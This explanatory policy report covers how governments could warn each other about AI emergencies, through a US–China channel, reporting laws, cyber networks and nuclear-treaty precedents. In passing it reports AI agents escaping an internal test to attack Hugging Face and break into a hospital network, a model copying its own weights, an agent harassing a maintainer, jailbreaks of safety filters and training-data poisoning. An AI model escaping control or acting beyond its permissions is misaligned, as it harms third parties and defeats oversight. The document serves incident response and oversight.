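Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second statement is narrower because it covers only major actions, not every military decision. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains either version. China's Xinhua news agency quoted Xi more generally on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).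 The understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis because both sides put the earlier one in writing.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's report on that meeting mentions unresolved tariff issues, which may well take up most of the leaders' attention.

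### What the public texts leave open

Neither government has published what would trigger use of the channel. The American government has also not disclosed who will staff it or how quickly they must respond, according to La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026). Some of these details may exist in confidential drafts, and a government has good reason to keep the telephone number secret. But developers need to know what to report, and hospitals and power companies need to know whom to tell, so at least the triggers will have to become public.

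Experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier and more frequent warnings than Chan's, which in his example would come only after the hospital had closed. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, included deliberate attacks using AI, which the IAPS design would cover only if no state was clearly behind them. She wanted both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear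 command systems.

The public texts also do not specify what should happen after an alert. The recipient could confirm receipt, ask questions, share what it sees on its own networks, or do nothing. The least demanding useful rule would require the recipient to acknowledge the alert within a fixed time, because a sender who hears nothing cannot tell whether the recipient is working on the problem, ignoring the message or preparing to retaliate.

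### Concessions, secrets and excluded neighbours

China has asked for something in return for taking part in earlier mechanisms, so American officials have reason to fear it will do so again. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both want it about equally, and they see some evidence that both do. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model appears to have moved the Trump administration towards closer oversight of frontier models, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a concern. The way the two countries reached the September agreement is less encouraging, because officials discussed the channel within trade consultations and the leaders announced it together with arrangements for lower tariffs on 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction. If the tariff truce collapses, the channel could collapse too. Running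 it from offices that have no part in the trade talks would offer some protection.

Both sides worry about exposing secrets. Trump does not want to share America's technological lead, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA reported. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. IAPS proposes limiting messages to facts about the incident, set out in a standard template that draws on existing ones such as the OECD's reporting framework. This would keep out model weights and training methods, which the recipient doesn't need to block an agent. But a warning that an agent got in through an unknown flaw in common software would still reveal the flaw to the other government's hackers, so the sender would sometimes have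 to describe how to block the agent and leave out how it got in.

The objection that a direct channel excludes other countries, including Australia, is harder to answer. Elmgren and Koh would leave room for more participants later, but neither the United States nor China has promised to admit any. In the meantime, each government could agree to pass relevant warnings on to its partners. That would not help countries that are partners of neither, and Truby's case for a universal plan is strongest for those countries.

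Both governments also divide responsibility for AI among institutions that don't always agree. In Washington, Bessent has led the talks from the Treasury, while the IAPS would give the channel to the State Department. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary has disagreed with Bessent about selling chips to China. In Beijing, the diplomats who are used to talking to foreigners depend on a separate regulator for the facts. A joint office like the nuclear centre would solve the problem on the American side. The Americans can do little about the Chinese side except insist on regular tests, some at night, of whether a message gets from the Foreign Ministry to an engineer.

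A direct channel can carry only what the government at each end knows. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Elmgren and Koh agree that these systems are underdeveloped and that a government's limited knowledge of incidents at home could cause confusion abroad. But they would not wait for the systems before setting up the channel, because that will take time and the risks are growing quickly. The governments can work on both at once. Until companies have to report, though, an American official who receives a worried inquiry from Beijing may have to call an AI lab and rely on its voluntary cooperation.

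## The case for starting with national reporting laws and existing contact networks

Supporters of the third view would first address the problem that an official has to call an AI lab before answering Beijing. Whether a government uses a UN coordinator or a direct line, it cannot warn anyone about an incident that its companies have kept to themselves. They would therefore begin with laws that require developers to report incidents. Warnings would then go through networks of police officers and cybersecurity staff who already deal with their foreign counterparts.

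Triolo's advice to put domestic reporting first fits this view. He also told VOA that exchanges between the two governments would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the same article, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The Future Society already works on the domestic part, helping American federal and state officials and their European counterparts test how existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis.

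Elmgren and Koh object that waiting for domestic reporting may take too long. Recent lawmaking supports their objection, since the EU has just postponed some of its reporting duties and New York's act is not yet in force. The disagreement is mostly about how a few busy officials should spend the next year, and one advantage of reporting laws is that a country can pass them without a rival's consent.

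### What the laws require

The main rules differ in who has to report as well as in how quickly.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | On what | Within what time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code |
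| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, once the postponed high-risk rules apply |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
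| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state | Safety incidents | About 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of computer networks | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

The EU has separate rules for AI models and the products built on them. For models, Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, doesn't specify how many days developers have to report an incident. Those deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. A signatory has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious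 cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Each deadline runs from when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Engineers who have lost track of some agents may therefore not have to report yet. If they learn that the agents are inside a hospital network, they would normally have five days to report. The code's initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Those recommendations could include how to block the agents, which is what the hospital most needs to know. The analysis of causes can wait for a later report. The schedule for later reports suits an investigation better than an emergency.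 The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The code is also weaker than a statute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July, notes in a recital that such codes have "limited legal effect". A developer that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay, but could dispute what counts as undue delay.

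The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the duty to report for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a product. A company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so the law already permits the three-line message that would be useful in the first hours. During its investigation, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause unless it has told the authorities beforehand, which gives engineers who want to make changes a good reason to call early. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately, whether or not they have acted. A warning would therefore reach the Commission without a new treaty, though the article does not provide for passing it on to governments outside the EU.

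Most of this has to wait because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. It adds that the Omnibus also postponed the classification of systems as high-risk, and without it Article 73 has hardly anything to apply to.

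The same regulation simplified reporting for the largest developers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now exclusively supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive serious incident reports. When a chatbot or coding agent from such a company causes harm, the company can report on both the model and the product to the same office.

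Companies may still hesitate to report incidents for fear of incriminating themselves. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) says that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but warns that the law may not cover the next such incident.

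### American states and the Chinese government

In the United States, state laws impose the reporting duties. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes California's and New York's laws as part of a wider convergence among governments that disagree about most of AI policy but want companies to disclose serious safety failures. However, the reports go to state officials, and any warning to China or Canada would have to come from the federal government. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to.

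Federal policy has concentrated on the period before release. GCSP reports that an executive order in June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before public release. Officials who have tested a model will understand a warning about it more quickly, but a voluntary testing programme does not oblige a company to warn them if it loses track of its AI agents after release.

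China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes. The plan, written for officials, grades emergencies by severity, assigns responsibility for them to different levels of government, and has lower levels report to higher ones. Beijing can therefore handle an AI emergency through the chain of command it already uses for floods. The plan is less helpful for learning about an incident that only a company's engineers have noticed.

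China's cybersecurity rules fill part of that gap. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. These are by far the shortest deadlines in the table, but they mainly cover incidents on an organisation's own network. A Shanghai hospital would have to report an intrusion almost at once, but the rules would fit less well if a Chinese laboratory's AI agents got into a foreign hospital's network while the laboratory's own systems worked normally.

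Europe has a similar imbalance. Under its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, hospitals and other essential services must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The AI developer may have five days. A government could know about the damage for most of a week before it heard from the people who know the cause. Reporting laws can shorten this wait only if they bring developers' deadlines closer to those of the victims.

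### Ortega's 24-hour proposal

The most detailed plan for requiring faster reporting comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American law require frontier developers to notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at most.

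Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The case might claim that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training attack critical infrastructure. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the company finds that someone is using the model to learn how to attack an electricity substation, its staff can see that the claim was wrong and call to report it without waiting for a blackout or debating whether one is likely.

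The agency would take reports through a 24-hour emergency line or a short form covering what happened, its effects and what the company has done about it. If the danger continued, the agency would coordinate containment with other departments and the affected companies. Afterwards, it could demand documents, logs and access to the model to find the cause, and it could order changes to safety procedures at every relevant developer, including those that had not had an incident.

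In Ortega's hypothetical example, an attacker uses a frontier model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. Six hours after discovering this, the developer phones the agency with what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet succeeded and passes the details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts an investigation and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's safety filter. It then requires developers to test future models against similar tricks before release.

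The 24-hour limit has good precedents in other dangerous industries. Ortega found that American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on severity, and that laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism from containment. Aircraft operators must report an accident immediately. GCSP favours about 72 hours for AI because it says this matches practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but the American aircraft and nuclear rules that Ortega cites are much stricter. These precedents show that companies can report within a day. They are weaker evidence of how quickly a company will notice an incident, since a reactor has alarms for known faults, while an AI agent may do something that no alarm was built to detect.

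A developer would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, because a claim left out of the case cannot fail. Ortega suggests letting the agency review the cases before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Almost any serious misuse would weaken such a claim. The agency would need skilled engineers to judge these claims and to investigate afterwards, and Ortega does not say where it would find them.

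A larger gap is that the proposal covers only models the public can use, while the OpenAI agents that later attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Ortega allows that security cases could in principle also cover a company's internal use, and after 2026 any law based on the proposal should include that extension. The proposal also has the agency warn companies and officials at home but not foreign governments. For an AI emergency, the agency would also need to give a shortened version of the report to whoever handles contacts abroad.

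### Networks that could carry the warning

The EU has the most elaborate network for this purpose, although it was designed for cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025) sets out who talks to whom at the technical, operational and political levels. It was a proposal, but most of the roles it describes rest on laws that were already in force.

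The CSIRTs Network connects technical staff from the member states' computer security incident response teams and CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions. They exchange information about incidents, near misses, threats and software flaws. A member that believes an incident may affect it can ask the others to discuss what they have seen. If card payments failed in one country while a hospital was under attack in a neighbouring one, the two national teams could compare traffic the same morning and find that both intrusions came from the same rented servers. They could do this without knowing whether an AI agent was responsible.

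Crisis managers from national cyber authorities work together in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. They assess how far the damage might spread, propose ways to limit it and advise political leaders. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the secretariat of both EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network, which links national incident response teams. It also helps engineers, crisis managers and ministers share information. In the most serious cases, the country holding the presidency of the Council of the EU can activate a political crisis mechanism that brings the governments together.

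These networks could pass on an intruder's addresses, the flaw it exploited and the services it had disrupted. They are less well placed to learn whether the intruder is a human or an AI, because a developer sends its report to the AI Office, which the blueprint does not list among its actors. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which observes both networks and becomes a member of EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident threatens, so the Commission could share the developer's report with them. It would need a standing instruction to do so, with a named contact and a telephone number. Otherwise, the report may stay with regulators while the response teams look for a human hacker.

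Beyond Europe, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to name a contact whom the others can reach at any hour, usually a police officer or prosecutor. These contacts can ask a counterpart to have computer data preserved before a company deletes it, give technical advice, and help find a suspect. After an AI intrusion, they could secure the logs of the servers the agents used, which might be the only record of where else the agents went. But a request to preserve evidence depends on a criminal investigation and does not serve as a warning. If a developer's agents acted on nobody's orders, the police may not be sure there is a crime to investigate. The convention's parties include the United States but not China.

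A United Nations directory is more likely to connect governments across that divide. Since 2024, governments have been able to register diplomatic and technical contacts there for serious cyber incidents. A small country that has no agreement with Washington or Beijing could use it to find the right office, which is some help to the states that Truby worries about. The diplomatic contact could also assure other governments that no attack was under way. However, governments join the directory voluntarily, and a listed contact has no duty to send a warning or to act on one.

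None of these duty officers is likely to know much about frontier models. The staff of the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024, do. They test models for dangerous capabilities and work on common testing methods. They could tell a response team what the missing agents can do, which safeguards they are known to evade, and whether a proposed way of stopping them would probably work. But China is not a member of the network. Governments also created it for research and testing rather than emergency alerts, so someone would have to alert an institute's staff before they could help.

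The networks therefore complement each other quite well and would be easy to connect. A cyber response team that suspects an AI agent is behind an incident should have the after-hours number of its national AI institute, and the institute should know which diplomat is listed in the UN directory. Governments could add these contacts to existing procedures in a few weeks and test them in the next cyber exercise. Deciding what each office may tell the others would take longer, particularly when the information belongs to a company.

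### AI emergencies without a break-in

The usual objection to relying on cyber channels is that some AI emergencies involve no security breach. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and almost a trillion dollars in market value disappeared within minutes, without any break-in. If AI agents caused a similar collapse today, a cyber response team might correctly report that no network was under attack. Reporting laws have a related problem, since the draft EU guidelines on Article 73 assume that one system causes one incident.

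Supporters of existing networks have a reasonable reply for the kind of emergency that has worried governments most in 2026, an AI agent escaping from its developer. The agent has to reach other people's computers through a network, where it leaves much the same traces as a human intruder. Cyber teams are therefore the right people to call, even if they learn only later what they were dealing with. For a market collapse, central banks and financial regulators have their own contacts. The cyber duty officer would only have to recognise that the call should go to them and transfer it, without needing to understand the trading systems.

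The reply is weakest where harm begins with a conversation. Suppose a model has given someone real help in making a pathogen. A response team would have no intrusion to detect, and doctors might see the first patients only weeks later. Until then, the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. Ortega's rule would cover this case if the developer had claimed that its model could not give such help, because the conversation would disprove the claim before anyone fell ill. The agency would then have to alert health authorities at home and abroad, which a list of cyber contacts would not include.

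## When a government must warn others: the nuclear accident rules and tests of AI triggers

When a government learns from a domestic developer's logs that a model has helped someone make a pathogen, it has to decide whether to tell other countries. Proposals differ on how much choice it should have. Truby's plan would make the decision depend on an agreed trigger, while Elmgren and Koh would leave it to the government's judgement. Governments had a similar disagreement about nuclear accidents forty years ago. They settled it with a short treaty, and there is now a record of how that treaty has worked.

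### What the 1986 convention requires

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. Negotiators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear body in Vienna, finished a treaty on warning other countries of nuclear accidents in four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The agency's 1984 guidelines on reporting accidents probably helped by serving as a rough draft. The Soviet Union had helped write those guidelines but still delayed disclosing the accident. The agency's head, Hans Blix, said of the new treaty that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

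The first two articles of the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) set out the obligation. Article 1 covers accidents involving the facilities or activities of a state, or of any person or company under its jurisdiction. The duty to warn is triggered when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Because the test includes "likely" and "could", a government has to warn before anyone is hurt. An AI treaty with the same clause on companies would make the United States responsible for warnings about OpenAI's agents, no matter who instructed them.

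The article's weak point is that it sets no numerical threshold for safety significance. The state that had the accident decides whether its neighbours might be in danger, at a time when it may understand the accident poorly and would prefer it to be minor. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, said the authorities had stayed silent over Chernobyl because they had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. The Netherlands suggested that states also voluntarily report every accident that leads to an emergency response outside the plant's fence. A duty officer can quickly check whether such a response, such as an evacuation, is under way. The conference sent the idea to the agency's board for later discussion, along with other proposals to lower the threshold.

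Under Article 2 the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country that the accident affects or may affect. It can notify those countries directly or through the agency, and the first message need only give the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then "promptly" send a fuller account. Article 5 lists eight kinds of data for it, including the assumed cause, the weather that will carry the release and the protective measures under way. The state has to send only what it has at the time, so it can comply before it has confirmed the cause, but it must add to the account until the emergency ends. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender has marked it confidential. Article 6 requires the sender to answer an affected state's questions promptly, as far as it reasonably can.

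Each state must also name a point of contact that is available at all times, and the IAEA must keep the list and pass any notification on at once to its members and to other countries at risk. Article 9 invites states to make bilateral arrangements on the same subject. The nuclear rules therefore let governments have both a universal treaty and a direct line, though the debate about AI is sometimes framed as a choice between the two.

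Military accidents were the hardest subject, and the negotiators made notification of them optional. Article 3 says that states "may" notify accidents that fall outside Article 1, which can include accidents with nuclear weapons. The five states that then acknowledged having nuclear weapons promised to report such accidents voluntarily if a neighbour was likely to be affected. China repeated the promise in a note to the IAEA of 24 November 1986. India objected that fallout from a weapon is as harmful as fallout from a power station. Its declaration, in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), calls the treaty defective for this reason but says that India ratified it anyway because of the five promises.

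A government that breaks the rules faces little risk of being taken to court. Article 11 allows either side in a dispute to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of failed consultation, but it also lets states opt out. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all did so on signing. The opt-out may be one reason the treaty spread so widely. It has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

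### How the IAEA runs the system

Messages go to the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, which keeps the list of contact points, according to the IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting*. Since 2011, contact points have mainly posted their reports on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), which alerts the other users. The IAEA says the site works around the clock and carries urgent notifications whatever the cause of the emergency. Accepting notifications regardless of cause matters for AI, because a contact point that had to classify an event as an accident, crime or attack before posting would often have to wait for days. The agency's operations manual, which the IAEA (2012) revised after Fukushima, also covers criminal and unauthorised acts, not only accidents.

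On 1 January 2024 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa Prefecture in Japan. Just over an hour later, according to an account on Energy Jobline, the IAEA's duty manager received a message on USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. At midday a second message reported that all of them were fine. Japan probably had no duty to report anything, because no radioactive material had escaped. It still sent an early warning, which took little effort, and corrected it a few hours later. Nobody accused it of raising a false alarm.

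Contact points also practise on a mirror site of USIE, which the IAEA says is reserved for exercises, so staff can send realistic test alerts without the risk that another country mistakes them for real ones. According to the IAEA, the Centre runs and evaluates the exercises and posts its findings for all member states. Similar exercises could be added to any AI channel at little expense.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is instead meant to tell the public how serious an event was. It rates events from 1 to 7, with levels 1 to 3 for incidents and 4 to 7 for accidents. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and settled on 7, the same as Chernobyl, only in April. If the duty to warn had depended on the rating, other governments would have taken a month to learn that they were in a major emergency. Truby's severity scale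 for AI would have the same problem, so it should guide the size of the response, while a simpler test should determine when to warn.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

On 28 April 1986, monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, detected radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials established that their own reactors were sound and that the wind was coming from the Soviet Union, and asked the Soviet government what had happened. The Soviet government, which had kept silent about the accident, admitted it that evening.

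Japan could not have concealed the Fukushima accident, because the tsunami and the explosions were on live television. It struggled to provide the follow-up information that Article 5 requires, because officials were themselves having trouble learning the state of the reactors. About a week after the earthquake, the IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo, in part to get better information. In June, while the response was still going on, the agency launched USIE to replace two older systems, as World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reported. Engineers had been developing it since 2009.

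The most awkward case for the convention came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in reactor fuel. French and German radiation experts used wind data to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel. Russia denied that its plant was the source, and no state has ever declared a release. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger anybody, so a government that knew the source could have used the same vague threshold that Shcherbina invoked in 1986 to argue that the duty in Article 1 never arose.

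Independent detection therefore gives governments a good reason to comply, but does not guarantee that they will. A government that knows its neighbours will detect the radioactive cloud gains only a day or two by hiding it, and looks dishonest afterwards. Detection also cannot replace a warning from the country where the accident happened. In 2017 Europe's scientists could measure the ruthenium and estimate roughly where it had come from, but they could not tell from their filters what had gone wrong or whether more was on the way.

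Article 8 of the convention requires the IAEA, on request, to study how to set up radiation monitoring in a country that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a nuclear state outside the convention. The agency now also runs a system for sharing monitoring data, which its slides list among its notification tools (IAEA, 2022).

### Who could detect an AI incident from outside

AI has no exact equivalent of the Swedish monitor. Radioactive particles drift with the wind, and their composition gives clues about their source. An AI agent's traffic may reach a hospital through rented servers in three countries, which obscures its origin, and a stolen model running on a criminal's own computers emits no signal for outsiders to detect.

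There are partial substitutes. The hospital's own logs record what the intruder did, and a cloud company can see who rented the servers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tests its warning criteria on ten incidents, which include some of the best examples. In one, outside security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. In another, the media-auditing firm NewsGuard questioned ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the claims of a pro-Kremlin network of websites 33 per cent of the time. Developers had seen no sign of the Russian campaign in their own systems. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) points out that national intelligence services and investigative journalists had to uncover such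 campaigns.

Outsiders are thus fairly good at finding AI incidents that leave traces in public or on a victim's network, but much worse at finding those that have so far happened only inside a company, where an early warning would help most. Governments could improve detection by pooling traces of suspected AI intrusions, as the nuclear agency pools radiation readings, and by helping countries without an AI industry look for them. They could also give outside testers regular access to developers' logs. Until they do, a duty to notify about AI will depend more on the honesty of companies and governments than the nuclear duty does.

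### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to write the trigger itself. They began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI law, incident databases and the emergency rules of other industries, and kept eight. An official would go through them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the scope of the rules, or in an excluded field such as military use?
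3. Does it meet one of a few conditions that call for immediate escalation, whatever harm has occurred so far?
4. Is it a single event or part of a pattern?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders, and would containing it take more than one country?
7. Could it leave irreversible harm that reaches beyond the country concerned?
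8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other developers or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" mobilises an international response, "alert" passes on information or offers help, and "discard" means no international action.

The group left intent out of its eight considerations because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and do not need it to decide whether other countries should know. The health regulations likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. For the hospital with an intruder in its network, leaving out intent would remove the question most likely to delay a warning. The group also rejected the size of the economic loss as a separate test, since it would exclude harms that cost no money.

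They then applied the criteria to the ten incidents and to variants in which they changed a detail, such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Thousands of users of the chatbot Grok made images of people without consent, including minors, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
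| Psychological harm | OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Influence campaign | Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, funded AI-written fake news on sites posing as real outlets | Escalate |
| Data poisoning | A GRU-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in the material from which chatbots learn | Escalate |
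| Exposed database | Researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook | Alert |
| Hostile coding agent | An agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a suspected poison attack in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israeli forces reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
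| Unreported threat | OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Of the ten incidents, five escalate, two produce an alert and three drop out. These totals don't show how accurate the criteria are, because nobody knows which incidents needed an international response, and the same researchers chose the cases, wrote the criteria and applied them.

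Of the five cases that escalate, only the espionage campaign looks much like an emergency in the sense used here, one that requires waking a duty officer. Sexualised deepfakes and poisoned training data also call for countries to work together, but over weeks. If both kinds of case arrive through the same channel under the same label, recipients will soon stop treating them as urgent. A warning protocol would need to separate cases that another government should know about the same night from those that several governments should deal with together.

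The ricin case is more troubling. It is excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, whereas Truby's definition, which includes credible suspicion, would at least keep it under consideration. The criteria do let an official record the level of confidence in the finding on AI's role, so the remedy may be as simple as issuing an alert when confidence is low but the possible harm is grave. Military targeting is excluded for the same reason that weapons fell outside the nuclear convention's duty, and India's complaint applies again. A power grid failure harms a neighbouring country just as much if a military AI system causes it as if a chatbot company's agent does.

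### Four ways a trigger can miss an incident

The exercise was more useful for finding faults in existing rules. Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and identified four designs that lead officials to overlook incidents.

Judging each incident alone can miss harm that builds up across many. A single deepfake would never concern a foreign ministry, but thousands an hour from one tool might. The group proposes adding up small incidents that share a cause and fall within a set period. The shared cause could be a common model or dataset, similar behaviour in different models, or the same adversary. Companies would need to pool their data, which they don't currently do.

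Triggers that look only for events can also miss ongoing harms. The figure for ChatGPT users in distress, for example, describes a condition with no clear start date. For such harms, the researchers suggest agreeing on a normal level and reporting a sudden jump or a sustained rise above it. Nobody has a good baseline yet because companies publish only occasional figures, and without a shared baseline each developer in effect sets its own.

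A threshold can also be worded so that the person who has to apply it can't tell whether it has been met. The AI Act counts any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious. An engineer on the night shift cannot make that judgment, which could take a court two years. The researchers want governments to agree beforehand on measurable proxies. The Dutch proposal of 1986 was a proxy of this kind. The phrase "radiological safety significance" has no such proxy and is hard to apply for the same reason.

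The fourth fault, and the most serious for emergencies, is to wait for confirmed harm, which developers are seldom in a position to see.

These findings come from a walkthrough, in which researchers read a description of an incident and decide how the rules would apply. The method is good at exposing rules that nobody can apply. It is less useful for predicting what would happen in a real emergency, because the researchers already knew how each incident ended and faced no pressure from ministers. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different judgements, and that a severity scale covering both deaths and damage to democracy involves value judgements. They recommend exercises with governments and companies as the next step. None of the ten incidents involved stolen weights or a frontier system that had escaped its developer, so the sample hardly tests the trigger that matters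 most in an emergency.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

That trigger is the third criterion. Under it, an incident goes straight to escalation if it meets any of three conditions:

- A model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that would significantly help people to do harm once its safeguards were gone.
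- An AI system has evaded the control of its frontier developer.

Gomez and Machado argue that in each case there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole path from cause to damage. The idea has precedents. The nuclear convention applies even when a release is only likely, and the health regulations list a few diseases that states must always notify.

Suppose a developer discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its best model to a rented server abroad. The developer does not know who did it, and there is no known victim.

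A trigger based on harm misses a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53, for example, treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so an official who hears that nobody has been hurt would record it as a burglary. Suppose that six weeks later the thieves use the model to attack a power company in a third country. The company's engineers cannot tell which model was used, and the developer notices nothing because the copy runs on the thieves' own machines. Neither can connect the harm to the theft, so the trigger may fail even then. The EU's code of practice does better because it treats a serious breach of a model's security as reportable whether or not it has caused harm.

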